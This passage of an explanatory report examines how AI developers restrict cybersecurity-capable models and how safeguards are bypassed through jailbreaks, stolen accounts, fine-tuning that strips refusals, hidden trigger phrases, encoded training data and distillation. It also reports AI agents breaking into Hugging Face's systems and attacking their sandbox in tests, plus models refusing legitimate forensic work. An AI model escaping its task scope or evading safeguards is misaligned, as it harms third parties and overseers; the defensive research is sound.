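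OpenAI's tests give a rough idea of how much this matters. On a collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. Suppose a misuser needs answers to 20 requests and repeats each one until it works, with the same chance of success every time. For the permissive variant, the example borrows GPT-5.6-Cyber's 95% completion rate:

| Model in the invented example | Chance per attempt | Attempts for 20 answers | Refusals on the way |
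|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive variant | 95% | 21 | 1 |
| Public model that refuses as often as Sol | 41% | 49 | 29 |
| Public model that refuses as often as Astra | 8.5% | 235 | 215 |

With the weaker public model, restricting the variant means a misuser needs 28 extra attempts, perhaps an afternoon's work. With the stronger one, the misuser needs 214 extra attempts, and someone who collects that many refusals is much more likely to attract attention. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can apply stricter limits to users flagged as potentially high risk, so later attempts may be harder than the first.

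The arithmetic is only illustrative, because the 95% comes from a different test and real attempts aren't independent. Someone who finds a reliable jailbreak won't get hundreds of refusals. The base model will then comply almost as often as the variant, and restricting the variant will withhold only the skills that its extra training added.

Mythos and Fable share the same weights, so Mythos has no underlying capability that Fable lacks. In April, when there was no public version of Mythos Preview, restricting it protected everything it could do beyond the best public alternative. Since Fable 5's release, restricting Mythos has been only as useful as Fable's safeguards are effective.

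OpenAI would keep some advantage, but its published results don't show how much. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Shao reports that this was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Cyber is also based on a newer generation of model, so the specialised training shouldn't get credit for the whole increase. A better comparison would be with Astra after someone had bypassed its safeguards.

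Anthropic has published a closer comparison for one skill. On a test with 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5, a public model, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. A misuser who completely defeated Opus 5.5's safeguards would therefore have most of Mythos's ability on this task. The gap could well be wider for harder work. Anthropic says a security firm found that every other leading model it tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

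Attackers can also choose open-weight models with far fewer restrictions, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and don't need to jailbreak them, as Bianco (2026) points out in *The safety penalty*. He thinks these models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. If he is right, restricting a variant adds little once an open-weight model can do the same work. Open-weight models can probably match, or nearly match, GPT-5.4-Cyber, since the best of them are only several months behind, but they probably can't match GPT-6 Cyber yet.

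The case for restriction is strongest when the variant is new and its base model is well guarded, and it weakens over time. OpenAI's current terms roughly follow this pattern. Blue customers get fewer refusals on older models such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Red customers get fewer refusals on Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

### Stolen accounts and trusted users

When a company grants access based on identity, an approved account becomes worth stealing, because a thief who logs in as a Red customer gets the permissive model without having to jailbreak it. Most of the login rules guard against this. A fake website can capture a password, but a physical security key won't work on it, and a stolen API key for GPT-6 Cyber is of little use from an IP address that isn't on the customer's list.

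These restrictions don't stop an approved user from attacking a system without authorization. OpenAI relies on legal attestations and monitoring, and the model refuses some requests even from Red customers. These measures should deter professionals with a reputation to lose, but they offer much less protection against someone who joined a security firm to get access.

An honest user can also lose control of the model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a simulation designed to draw models into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Verifying the user does not prevent this. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company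 trained its latest variant to stay within the scope researchers set. OpenAI also advises Daybreak customers to isolate their agents from sensitive systems and the open internet.

### Defenders on the wrong side

The Hugging Face incident is also critics' best example of safeguards hindering a defender. Bianco writes that the company's usual cloud model refused a forensic request when the company tried to investigate the break-in. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, and the switch delayed its response. Bianco calls such friction the "safety penalty". Attackers don't face it, and most security teams couldn't have switched as easily as a company whose business is hosting open-weight models.

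This objection is serious against strict public safeguards but weaker against restricting the variant. If OpenAI couldn't tell users apart, it would have to offer the permissive model to everyone or to no one. Trusted access lets at least some defenders use it. But a team in the middle of an attack can't wait for an application to be approved, so it needs approval in advance or, as Bianco recommends, another model ready to use.

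Some defenders will struggle to get access. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red. OpenAI also limits Daybreak to a customer's internal security work and refers firms that sell security services to a separate partner programme. If a small hospital outsources its security, its access may therefore depend on whether its supplier is a partner.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a broader problem: AI companies are helping to decide which defenders get the best tools. Fouad Matin, a cybersecurity researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI promised clear, objective criteria such as identity checks. But its current criteria include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which requires judgement and seems likely to favour large or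 well-known applicants.

Both companies have tried to compensate with money. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Anthropic is giving $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, and offers open-source projects free scans. But access alone doesn't make anyone safer, because someone still has to verify and fix the vulnerabilities the models find. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that the programme hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

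### Unequal access between countries

Glasswing's launch partners were all headquartered in the United States. Anthropic said at the time that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, so the selection was at least partly a matter of policy. The June expansion reached 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

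Access abroad can also depend on the US government. Export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and when they were lifted, Anthropic announced that it had restored the model for a set of US organisations. In August it said it was expanding Glasswing in collaboration with the US government. An electricity company outside the US can't plan its defences around a model that the US government may cut off.

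When Glasswing members repair widely used software such as Linux or a web browser, the fix can reach users in any country, so the usual reply is that everyone benefits. But such fixes don't help with software that only one country's railway or tax office uses. Tools such as Claude Security could fill part of this gap by giving customers scan results without direct access to Mythos. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment also covers defenders outside the United States.

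### Use through another company's platform

Many businesses use AI models through a cloud provider. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to Glasswing participants through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. OpenAI warned in April that on third-party platforms it may know less about who the user is, where they are working and what a request is for. It said permissive models might therefore come with limits on those platforms, and also for customers with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't keep their requests.

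Checking a customer once is much less useful if the company can't see what the customer does afterwards, which weakens the main argument for trusted access.

Customers who use OpenAI's Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock service still need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI lists only two Daybreak models for Bedrock, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which leaves out GPT-6 Cyber. API customers with zero data retention generally need a further arrangement, Private Safety Processing, before they can use Daybreak Red's newest model. Anthropic requires data retention for its programme, although some zero-retention options remain for certain customers and models, according to *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026).

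When a security company builds Mythos into its own product, Anthropic may know even less about the user, but the user can't ask Mythos for whatever they like. If the product returns only suggested patches, someone with a stolen login can get only those, though the patches may still reveal where the flaws are. The protection depends on how well the security company has confined the model to its task, and Anthropic says both it and its partners have measures to check this.

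## Which protections survive when someone else fine-tunes the model?

A security company that builds Mythos into its product uses the model as Anthropic made it. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and whoever does it may know little about the model's original safeguards.

Suppose the security engineer's employer wants a model that writes incident reports in the company's own style, and it has several thousand harmless old reports to use as training examples. It could wait for an AI developer to release a specialised model, pay to train a model on the developer's servers, download an open-weight model and train that, or distil a small model from a stronger one. The finished models might write equally good reports, but they would have very different protections.

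### What each kind of derived model inherits

| Safeguard | Developer's own fine-tune | Customer's fine-tune on the developer's servers | Fine-tune of open weights | Distillation by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Carries over in the weights, unless the developer chooses to reduce it | Carries over at first, but the customer's training can weaken it | Carries over at first, but anyone can remove it, on purpose or by accident | Doesn't carry over by itself; the student learns to refuse only if its training data contain refusals |
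| Safety classifiers | Carry over if the developer runs them on the new version | Carry over, because the developer still handles the traffic, but may work less well | Don't carry over; whoever runs the model decides whether to add any | Don't carry over; they can only block answers while the outsider is collecting them |
| Account checks | Carry over; the developer decides who gets access | Carry over for the customer, but often not for the customer's own users | Don't carry over; anyone with a copy can use it | Don't carry over; they apply to the person collecting answers, not to the student's users |
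| Monitoring | Carries over, within the limits of data-retention agreements | Carries over, within the same limits | Doesn't carry over; the developer never sees the traffic | Ends when the outsider stops querying the teacher |

Of these safeguards, only refusal training is stored in the weights, so it is the only one included in a copy of the model. The others last only while the developer runs the model, although a careful company can add its own filters to an open-weight model.

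Even on the developer's servers, an outer safeguard may work less well on a fine-tuned model than on the original. A classifier built for ordinary English could miss a harmful answer if the model has learned to write in encoded text. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity screening starts with a probe that reads activity inside the model, and fine-tuning changes that activity. A provider that let customers fine-tune such a model would probably have to retrain the probe, or at least check that it still worked.

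Account checks also cover fewer of the model's users. If the engineer's employer puts its report writer on a public website, the developer has checked the employer but none of the visitors.

The developer can still withdraw a model it hosts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* compares two OpenAI releases. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

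### How harmless data can weaken a refusal

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to bring its answers closer to those in the examples. The employer's examples come from incident reports, which don't include refusals, so every request gets a helpful answer. Training therefore reinforces helping thousands of times without ever reinforcing refusal. The weights behind the refusals can change, and nothing in the process corrects them. By contrast, nearly every example uses the model's knowledge of networks and malware.

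Refusals are also more fragile than the model's knowledge because they come from far less training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reviews several more specific explanations. One is that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so if fine-tuning changes those words, the model may go on to help. Other researchers have traced refusals to particular layers of the network, or found that fine-tuning weakens safety more when the new data resemble the original safety training data. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has shown that one of them accounts for most of the effect.

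Researchers can also find a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusals. The model complies more often when they weaken this pattern and refuses more often when they strengthen it. Such a small change can affect how often the model refuses, so refusing is probably at least partly separate from the knowledge it protects.

In 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM showed that fine-tuning can weaken the protections in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises three of their experiments. In the first, they trained the models on just 10 openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. Both models then answered most harmful requests. In the second, they got a similar result with examples that encouraged the models to do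 as they were told, which content filters did not flag. In the third, they used popular datasets with no harmful content, and the models still became less safe, but by a smaller amount.

The first experiment is good evidence that the models already had the capability. After the training, they helped with requests about bombs and malware, which the researchers had never trained them to do. Ten examples can't teach a model much chemistry or programming, so the training must have mainly removed the refusals. The third experiment matters more for the employer because it shows that good intentions and clean data don't guarantee that the refusals will survive.

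GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat are out of date, but the weakness remains. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described retraining on harmful examples as a way to disable safeguards. They also reported that nobody knows how well tamper-resistance training, which tries to make safeguards survive such changes, works against real attackers. Many people who download open-weight models have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, but a few have both. They could also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in a similar closed one, which is harder to probe directly because its provider monitors use.

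### What happened to models that people published

The 2023 experiments show what fine-tuning can do under controlled conditions. Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, examined what had happened to models that people had already fine-tuned and put online.

The researchers started with about 2,700 Hugging Face models derived from four small open-weight models. Keyword filtering cut these to about 1,300, and an AI model then scored how well each one's description documented its task, training method, data and safety. The researchers read the highest-scoring descriptions and picked a varied set by hand, including models for coding, models for calling software functions, and models that their makers had trained on harmful data or altered to refuse less. For the main tests, they kept two families, based on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and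 Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B.

They compared each derived model with the original on 15 public benchmarks, grouped into four measures. The first two were how well the model resisted harmful requests and how well it resisted requests for help with cyber misuse. The third was how often it accepted harmless requests, and the last was its general knowledge and reasoning. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is always better. The table gives the average change from the original model, in points:

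| Models | Resists harmful requests | Resists cyber misuse | Accepts harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, published average (8 models) | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Llama, recalculated without the raw model (7 models) | −3.1 | −0.6 | +2.4 | −9.0 |
| Qwen, published average (4 models) | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |

The recalculation is needed because the published Llama average includes the pretrained model, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. Han and Takahashi included it because they also wanted to see whether they could repair it. But fine-tuning had not weakened its refusals, and it had the worst scores of the eight on both safety measures. Without it, the average loss on cyber misuse nearly disappears.

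That leaves 11 models that people had fine-tuned or edited. Eight resisted harmful requests less well than the original, but only five did worse on cyber misuse, and six did better. All 11 lost some knowledge and reasoning ability.

These models' largest consistent loss was in capability, so they don't fit very well with the usual account, in which fine-tuning removes the refusals and leaves the capability. One likely reason is their size. They have between one and two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a small model may have little room to learn a new task without losing something else. The scoring may also overstate how well a damaged model resists harmful requests, because a model too impaired to give harmful help counts as having resisted.

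Some apparent safety gains are also just reluctance to comply. One Qwen derivative, Qwen3-1.7B-FC, improved by 18.5 points on harmful requests, but its score for accepting harmless ones fell by 29.7 points. It had become more reluctant overall, which doesn't help the employer and is little evidence of better judgement.

Individual results also varied widely around the averages. Sushi-Coder, a Qwen derivative for programming, lost 13.5 points on harmful requests and 15.8 on cyber misuse. A Llama derivative altered specifically to remove refusals lost only 1.9 points on harmful requests and improved slightly on cyber misuse. The models' descriptions were therefore a misleading guide to which one had lost more protection. Measuring the internal refusal pattern would also have missed the problem in Sushi-Coder, where the pattern had hardly shifted from the original. A company that downloads a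 fine-tuned model has to test its behaviour.

The study doesn't show how common such losses are. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included unsafe ones, so the sample doesn't represent Hugging Face as a whole. Four Qwen models are also too few for a reliable average. They used fixed benchmark questions, whereas a determined attacker would keep trying new approaches. Other benchmarks, such as TamperBench, cover deliberate tampering. The models' makers used different data and methods, so the comparison doesn't show which of their choices caused the losses.

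Han and Takahashi also tested a repair. They extracted the refusal pattern from each original model and added it to the derivatives as a small change to the weights, without new training. In the Llama family, this raised resistance to harmful requests by about 8.5 points on average, more than the models had lost, with little effect on knowledge or responses to harmless requests. This supports the view that refusals are partly separate from capability. In the Qwen family, the repair had a sharper trade-off between safety and usefulness.

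A patch like this could help the engineer's employer, which wants a safe model and would leave the patch in place. It doesn't stop someone who wants an unsafe model, because that person can remove it. Han and Takahashi don't claim that it withstands attackers who adapt to it or have access to the weights.

Open-weight models also tend to go through several rounds of fine-tuning by different people. The employer might download a version that one person fine-tuned from another person's fine-tune. *Open Technical Problems* warns that a single participant in such a chain can plant harmful behaviour, and that its length makes it harder to work out who is accountable, a question the law has yet to settle.

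### What a provider can do about its customers' fine-tunes

A company that lets customers fine-tune models on its own servers can try to prevent trouble by limiting which models it offers, screening the training data and testing the finished model.

According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, the only model Anthropic offered for fine-tuning in late 2025 was Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model available through Amazon's cloud. OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 in three sizes and a reasoning model called o4-mini, but not GPT-5, its leading model by then. Google's options included Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship at the time, with safety measures in place.

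If any customer could fine-tune GPT-5.4, some could try to make their own equivalent of GPT-5.4-Cyber, the restricted, more permissive variant. Offering only older models for fine-tuning doesn't stop customers from weakening refusals, but it limits the capabilities they can access by doing so.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It has barred new organisations from fine-tuning since May 7, 2026, and since July 2 it has also barred those that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can start new training until January 6, 2027. Finished models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4.1 will be on January 14, 2027. Tessl, a software company, links the decision to newer models that need less fine-tuning. If that is the reason, any safety benefit is a side effect, but the closure still removes one way of making a less guarded model.

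When OpenAI withdraws a model, that doesn't remove it everywhere, because Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models and sets its own dates. Under Microsoft's schedule, last updated in February (Microsoft, 2026), customers can keep using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for a year after training on that model ends.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how Microsoft checks fine-tuning jobs for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 before and after training. Before training, an automated check looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm in the customer's data, and the job fails if the check finds anything too severe. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and blocks it if it gives harmful answers too often. Customers can't change the thresholds.

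None of those four categories covers cybersecurity or biology. A fine-tune that made the model more likely to write exploits when asked could pass both checks, as long as its outputs stayed polite and non-violent. The checks may be adequate for the content they test for, but they provide little assurance about dual-use capabilities.

OpenAI also tests models after fine-tuning. Its *Supervised fine-tuning* says that each category of harm has its own pass mark, and that OpenAI blocks a model if too many of its answers in a category fail. The customer learns which categories failed, which lets an honest customer fix the data but also tells a dishonest one what to hide better. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests as well.

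### An AI auditor

Someone who wants to defeat these checks can use training examples that each look harmless. The finished model may also behave well until the user writes in a particular code or includes a secret trigger phrase, so a standard safety test misses the harmful behavior.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests an AI agent that could read the training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning. If the agent found something suspicious, such as examples written in code, it could learn the code from them, use it to ask the model a harmful question, and decode the answer. It then gave the fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10.

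The researchers tested the auditor on 13 fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models. Eight came from known attacks, all of which had got past the existing checks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The other five were harmless, including one that had learned about proteins and one that had learned Kashmiri. The auditor examined each model 20 times with each set of tools, because its verdict varied from one audit to the next. The table gives the share of audits that caught an attack, with the threshold set so that 1% of the audits of harmless models raised a false alarm:

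| What the auditor could do | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Question the models before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| Run a standard safety test | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Read the data, question the models and tailor the safety test to a suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All of the previous row, plus summarise the whole dataset and run code | 56.2% |

Reading the data helps most because the auditor then knows what to ask. With all its tools available, the auditor caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time, including two that relied on codes. It did worst on a model trained on lists of numbers that a misbehaving model had written, which contained no visible clue.

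The auditor's detection rate of 56.2% is a large improvement on checks that all eight attacks had passed. But an attacker would still get through almost half the time, and Egler and colleagues say the auditor isn't ready for use on a real service.

The false-alarm rate is also less certain than it looks. It comes from 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless models, so 1% is a single false alarm. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that one, the same auditor caught only 6.2% of attacks. When it had every tool except the ability to run code, it caught 4.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Running code helps with decoding, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap that large. More probably, one or two high scores for harmless models raised the threshold above the scores of most attacks.

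Other versions of the auditor performed better at a strict threshold. The version in the fourth row of the table caught 45.3% of attacks with no false alarms. In another version, a senior auditor reviewed the findings of 10 separate audits before giving its own score. It caught 49.4% with no false alarms, although it could only read the data and question the models. Either result may be more useful to a provider than the headline figure.

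Even a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% could create a lot of work. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, 10 of them malicious. The auditor would catch five or six of the malicious jobs and flag about 100 harmless ones. A team could review 100 cases, but automatically blocking them all would annoy many honest customers.

Some of the false alarms pointed to real problems. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't much use. Another model had learned from insecure code meant for teaching, which an attacker might find useful. The researchers had labelled these models harmless based on the purpose of their training, but the auditor judged their behaviour. If the engineer's employer accidentally weakened the refusals of its report-writing model, a good auditor should flag it, even though the employer had done nothing wrong. A provider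 therefore needs a response between approval and a ban, such as asking the customer to adjust the data and train again.

Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor because safeguards made the stronger Claude Opus 4 refuse to engage with coded text or material about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Auditors, like network defenders, sometimes need a more permissive model than the public gets.

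### Distillation: capability without the safeguards

A fine-tuned model starts with the original model's refusals, though fine-tuning may remove them. Distillation trains a separate student model on a teacher model's answers. The student doesn't start with the teacher's refusals and can't learn them from answers that contain none. The teacher's classifiers, account checks and monitoring don't transfer either, because they run on the servers that host the teacher.

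The capability can transfer quite well. OpenAI recommended the technique to its fine-tuning customers, and its *Supervised fine-tuning* says that a small model can learn to perform about as well as a larger one on a specific task. The dispute is about students that run outside OpenAI's servers. A student that runs on them keeps the outer safeguards, so the employer could train its report writer this way without creating much risk.

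The teacher model's safeguards still limit what an outsider can collect, but they only partly prevent a dangerous capability from being passed on. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, screen for both exploit writing and large-scale distillation. But an outsider can collect ordinary programming and reasoning, and a student model that improves at those may also get better at finding vulnerabilities. Dual-use skills can emerge without being a training goal, as they did in Anthropic's virus-shell test.

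A student model can pick up its teacher's misbehaviour as well as its skills, even when the teacher's output looks innocent, as happened with the model trained on lists of numbers. This may require the two models to share an architecture. Screening the training data for harmful content wouldn't catch the problem.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

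The Chinese officials are right that distillation is a standard technique. It isn't illegal in itself, and American companies use it on their own models. The American complaint can also be right, because it is about permission and scale. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Restricting access to American models would considerably slow the spread of dual-use capabilities if the official is right, but if the developers have made most of the progress themselves, tighter restrictions would achieve much less and place a heavy burden on legitimate users.

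Outsiders have little way of checking whether one model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of another. Bengio and colleagues describe research on detecting this, and on giving models identifying behaviours that would show up in models derived from them. Making those behaviours survive later changes to the model is still an unsolved problem. For now the best evidence is probably in the American companies' records of who sent their models unusually large numbers of requests, but those records can't show how much a student model learned from the answers.

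## Can the capability be kept out of the base model, or locked inside it?

Outer safeguards aren't part of a model's weights, and fine-tuning can undo refusal training. If the base model lacked the dangerous capability, an attacker would gain very little by removing its refusals.

A developer could leave the dangerous material out of the pretraining data or make a finished model unlearn it. It could also train the model so that outsiders struggle to restore the capability, or confine the capability to a part of the network that only approved users can switch on. The most careful experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the best of them concerns biology. The clearest published case from a leading model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, concerns hacking, where the intervention removed much less of the capability.

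### Leaving it out of the training data

Filtering discards documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining begins, so the weights never adjust to them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on the full dataset and the others on versions without text related to biological threats, training slightly longer on the remaining text so that the totals matched.

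The full filter has two stages because running an AI model over hundreds of millions of documents would take a lot of computing power. A simple program first looks for technical terms taken from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into the training data. A small classifier processes the rest to determine which to discard. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

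The researchers also tried a filter that discarded every document the first stage flagged. In the last phase of training, this filter removed 9.36% of documents, compared with 4.96% when the classifier made the final decision. The classifier would therefore have kept nearly half of the documents this filter removed.

The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. A model that always picked the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. In that format the filtered models did about as well as chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

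The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Protections added after pretraining had consistently failed within several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, often sooner. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps, and O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold improvement over those protections. Harmless fine-tuning on general encyclopaedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge. A company that fine-tuned such a model on old incident reports would be unlikely to restore the missing biology by accident.

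This is strong evidence for models of that size, but the attack was small. It used about 1/1,800 as much text as pretraining, and each run took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. A well-funded group could run the attack for much longer, and the experiment doesn't show when the resistance would fail.

Filtering the training data withholds the knowledge from every user, including people who develop vaccines. The developer also has to decide before training starts what to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that a mistake may only become apparent at the end of a long training run, and fixing it could mean starting again.

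Filtering doesn't always work, either. *Open Technical Problems* cites a study that found it ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. It is hard to say why, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. So far, filtering out a whole scientific field has worked better than filtering out a niche topic or a tendency such as toxic language.

### Making a finished model forget

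Unlearning starts with a pretrained model. The developer chooses some material for the model to forget and some for it to retain, then trains the model so that answers based on the first become unlikely while its other behaviour stays the same. This costs far less than repeating the pretraining, and a developer can do it after a test has revealed a problem.

Circuit breaking is a related method. It trains small additions to the network that scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful material. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with filtering:

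| Test | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Knows much less; near chance in the stricter format | Knows much less; slightly better protected on multiple choice |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Protection unchanged | Protection soon fails |
| Hostile fine-tuning | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails far sooner |
| A passage containing the answer | Uses the passage and answers well | Often fails to use the passage |
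| Hostile fine-tuning and a passage together | Fails | Fails |

A model with both protections resisted some attacks better than a model with only one, but no combination withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with helpful passages.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, explain why ordinary unlearning gives way. Training works through gradients, which show how to change each weight to make the training text more likely. Unlearning makes forbidden answers unlikely today, but it places no limit on the gradients that new forbidden text will produce tomorrow. For a single small training step, the researchers prove a limit on how much the forbidden capability can grow:

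gain ≤ η × L × ‖g‖ + a small remainder

Here η is the size of the step, and ‖g‖ is the size of the part of the attacker's gradient that affects the forbidden capability. L is a constant that limits how sharply the capability can change as the weights change. The formula doesn't include the model's current score, so two models can give the same answers now and still learn the forbidden material at very different speeds. The formula is only an upper limit, so a small gradient guarantees a slow start, but a large one doesn't prove that the model will learn quickly.

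The researchers therefore ran an experiment on a two-billion-parameter Qwen model, using facts it had not seen about 20 fictional authors. They applied several unlearning methods using some of the facts, then trained each resulting model on other facts about the same authors. They scored how readily each model reproduced those other facts, with higher scores meaning more readily.

The attack raised the score from 0.112 to 0.326 with a method called NPO, and from 0.032 to 0.257 with another called RMU. RMU looked much safer before the attack, with less than a third of NPO's score, but its score rose slightly more. A company that tested only the released model would have had no warning of these increases.

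### Making the capability hard to put back

Tamper-resistance training is meant to prepare a model for later attacks. In one version, the developer simulates an attack during training and adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, a well-known method of this kind, because it required a lot of compute and was delicate. Earlier tests had also found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

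Li and colleagues propose preemptive unlearning, an approach that takes less compute. It relies on the gates inside a network, which pass on some signals and largely shut off others. When the input to a gate is sufficiently negative, small changes to that input barely affect the output. Almost no training signal then passes back through the gate, so training can't easily adjust the weights behind it.

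The developer first trains a disposable copy of the model briefly on a sample of the forbidden material to see which gates respond most. The developer then trains the original model to keep those gates in the flat region. The same training makes forbidden answers less likely and is meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

This only works if the developer's sample predicts which parts of the network an attacker's different data will change most. In the experiment with fictional authors, it predicted this moderately well. The parts of the network that changed most on the sample also tended to change most under attack, with a correlation of 0.617. When the researchers blocked learning in the top 10% of those parts, the model gained 24.35% less forbidden knowledge.

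However, about three-quarters of the gain remained, and the researchers had imposed the block during the attacker's own training, which a real attacker would never allow. The full method instead builds the obstacle into the weights before release. It resisted relearning better than the ordinary unlearning methods across several model families, both on the fictional authors and on a public benchmark of dangerous knowledge.

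The researchers count an attack as successful only if the model stays useful afterwards. That rule is sensible for most purposes, since a ruined model helps few people, but it doesn't cover an attacker who wants one narrow skill and doesn't mind losing the others. Anyone with the weights can also study the closed gates and look for ways to reopen them. *Open Technical Problems* argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this laborious enough.

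### A module for vetted users

Filtering, unlearning and tamper resistance all deny the capability to vetted biologists as well as to unvetted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to train one network and give different users different parts of it.

The method is a form of gradient routing. Before pretraining, the developer adds a small module to the network for each sensitive field. During training, the developer controls which parts of the network each kind of text can change, so that the knowledge in virology papers, for example, collects in the virology module. Removing that module when the model runs takes away most of the knowledge and leaves a model that behaves much like one trained on filtered data.

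A company could then check a customer's credentials and switch on only the module that the customer needs. A virologist would get the virology module, a penetration tester would get the hacking module, and the public would get neither. A jailbreak that gets past a safety classifier reaches the full model, so an advantage of this approach is that no prompt can switch on an absent module. Someone with a stolen login could still get access.

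Roland and colleagues tested the method on synthetic stories and on realistic text about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. It disabled the chosen capabilities, preserved the others, and resisted later fine-tuning better than unlearning did.

They also compared models of increasing size, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further filtering set it back on the removed subjects, even though larger models might be expected to work out more of the missing material from everything else they have read. The loss on other subjects stayed small. The modular models followed the same pattern closely. This is encouraging, but Kimi K3, the base model of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 500 times as many as the largest model tested.

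The developer still has to sort the training text by subject, and sorting mistakes could leave some of the capability in the shared part of the network. With open weights, the method helps only if the developer leaves the sensitive modules out of the download, because anyone who received them could switch them on without credentials.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, announced K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. A large part of the added training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The tasks covered hundreds of fields.

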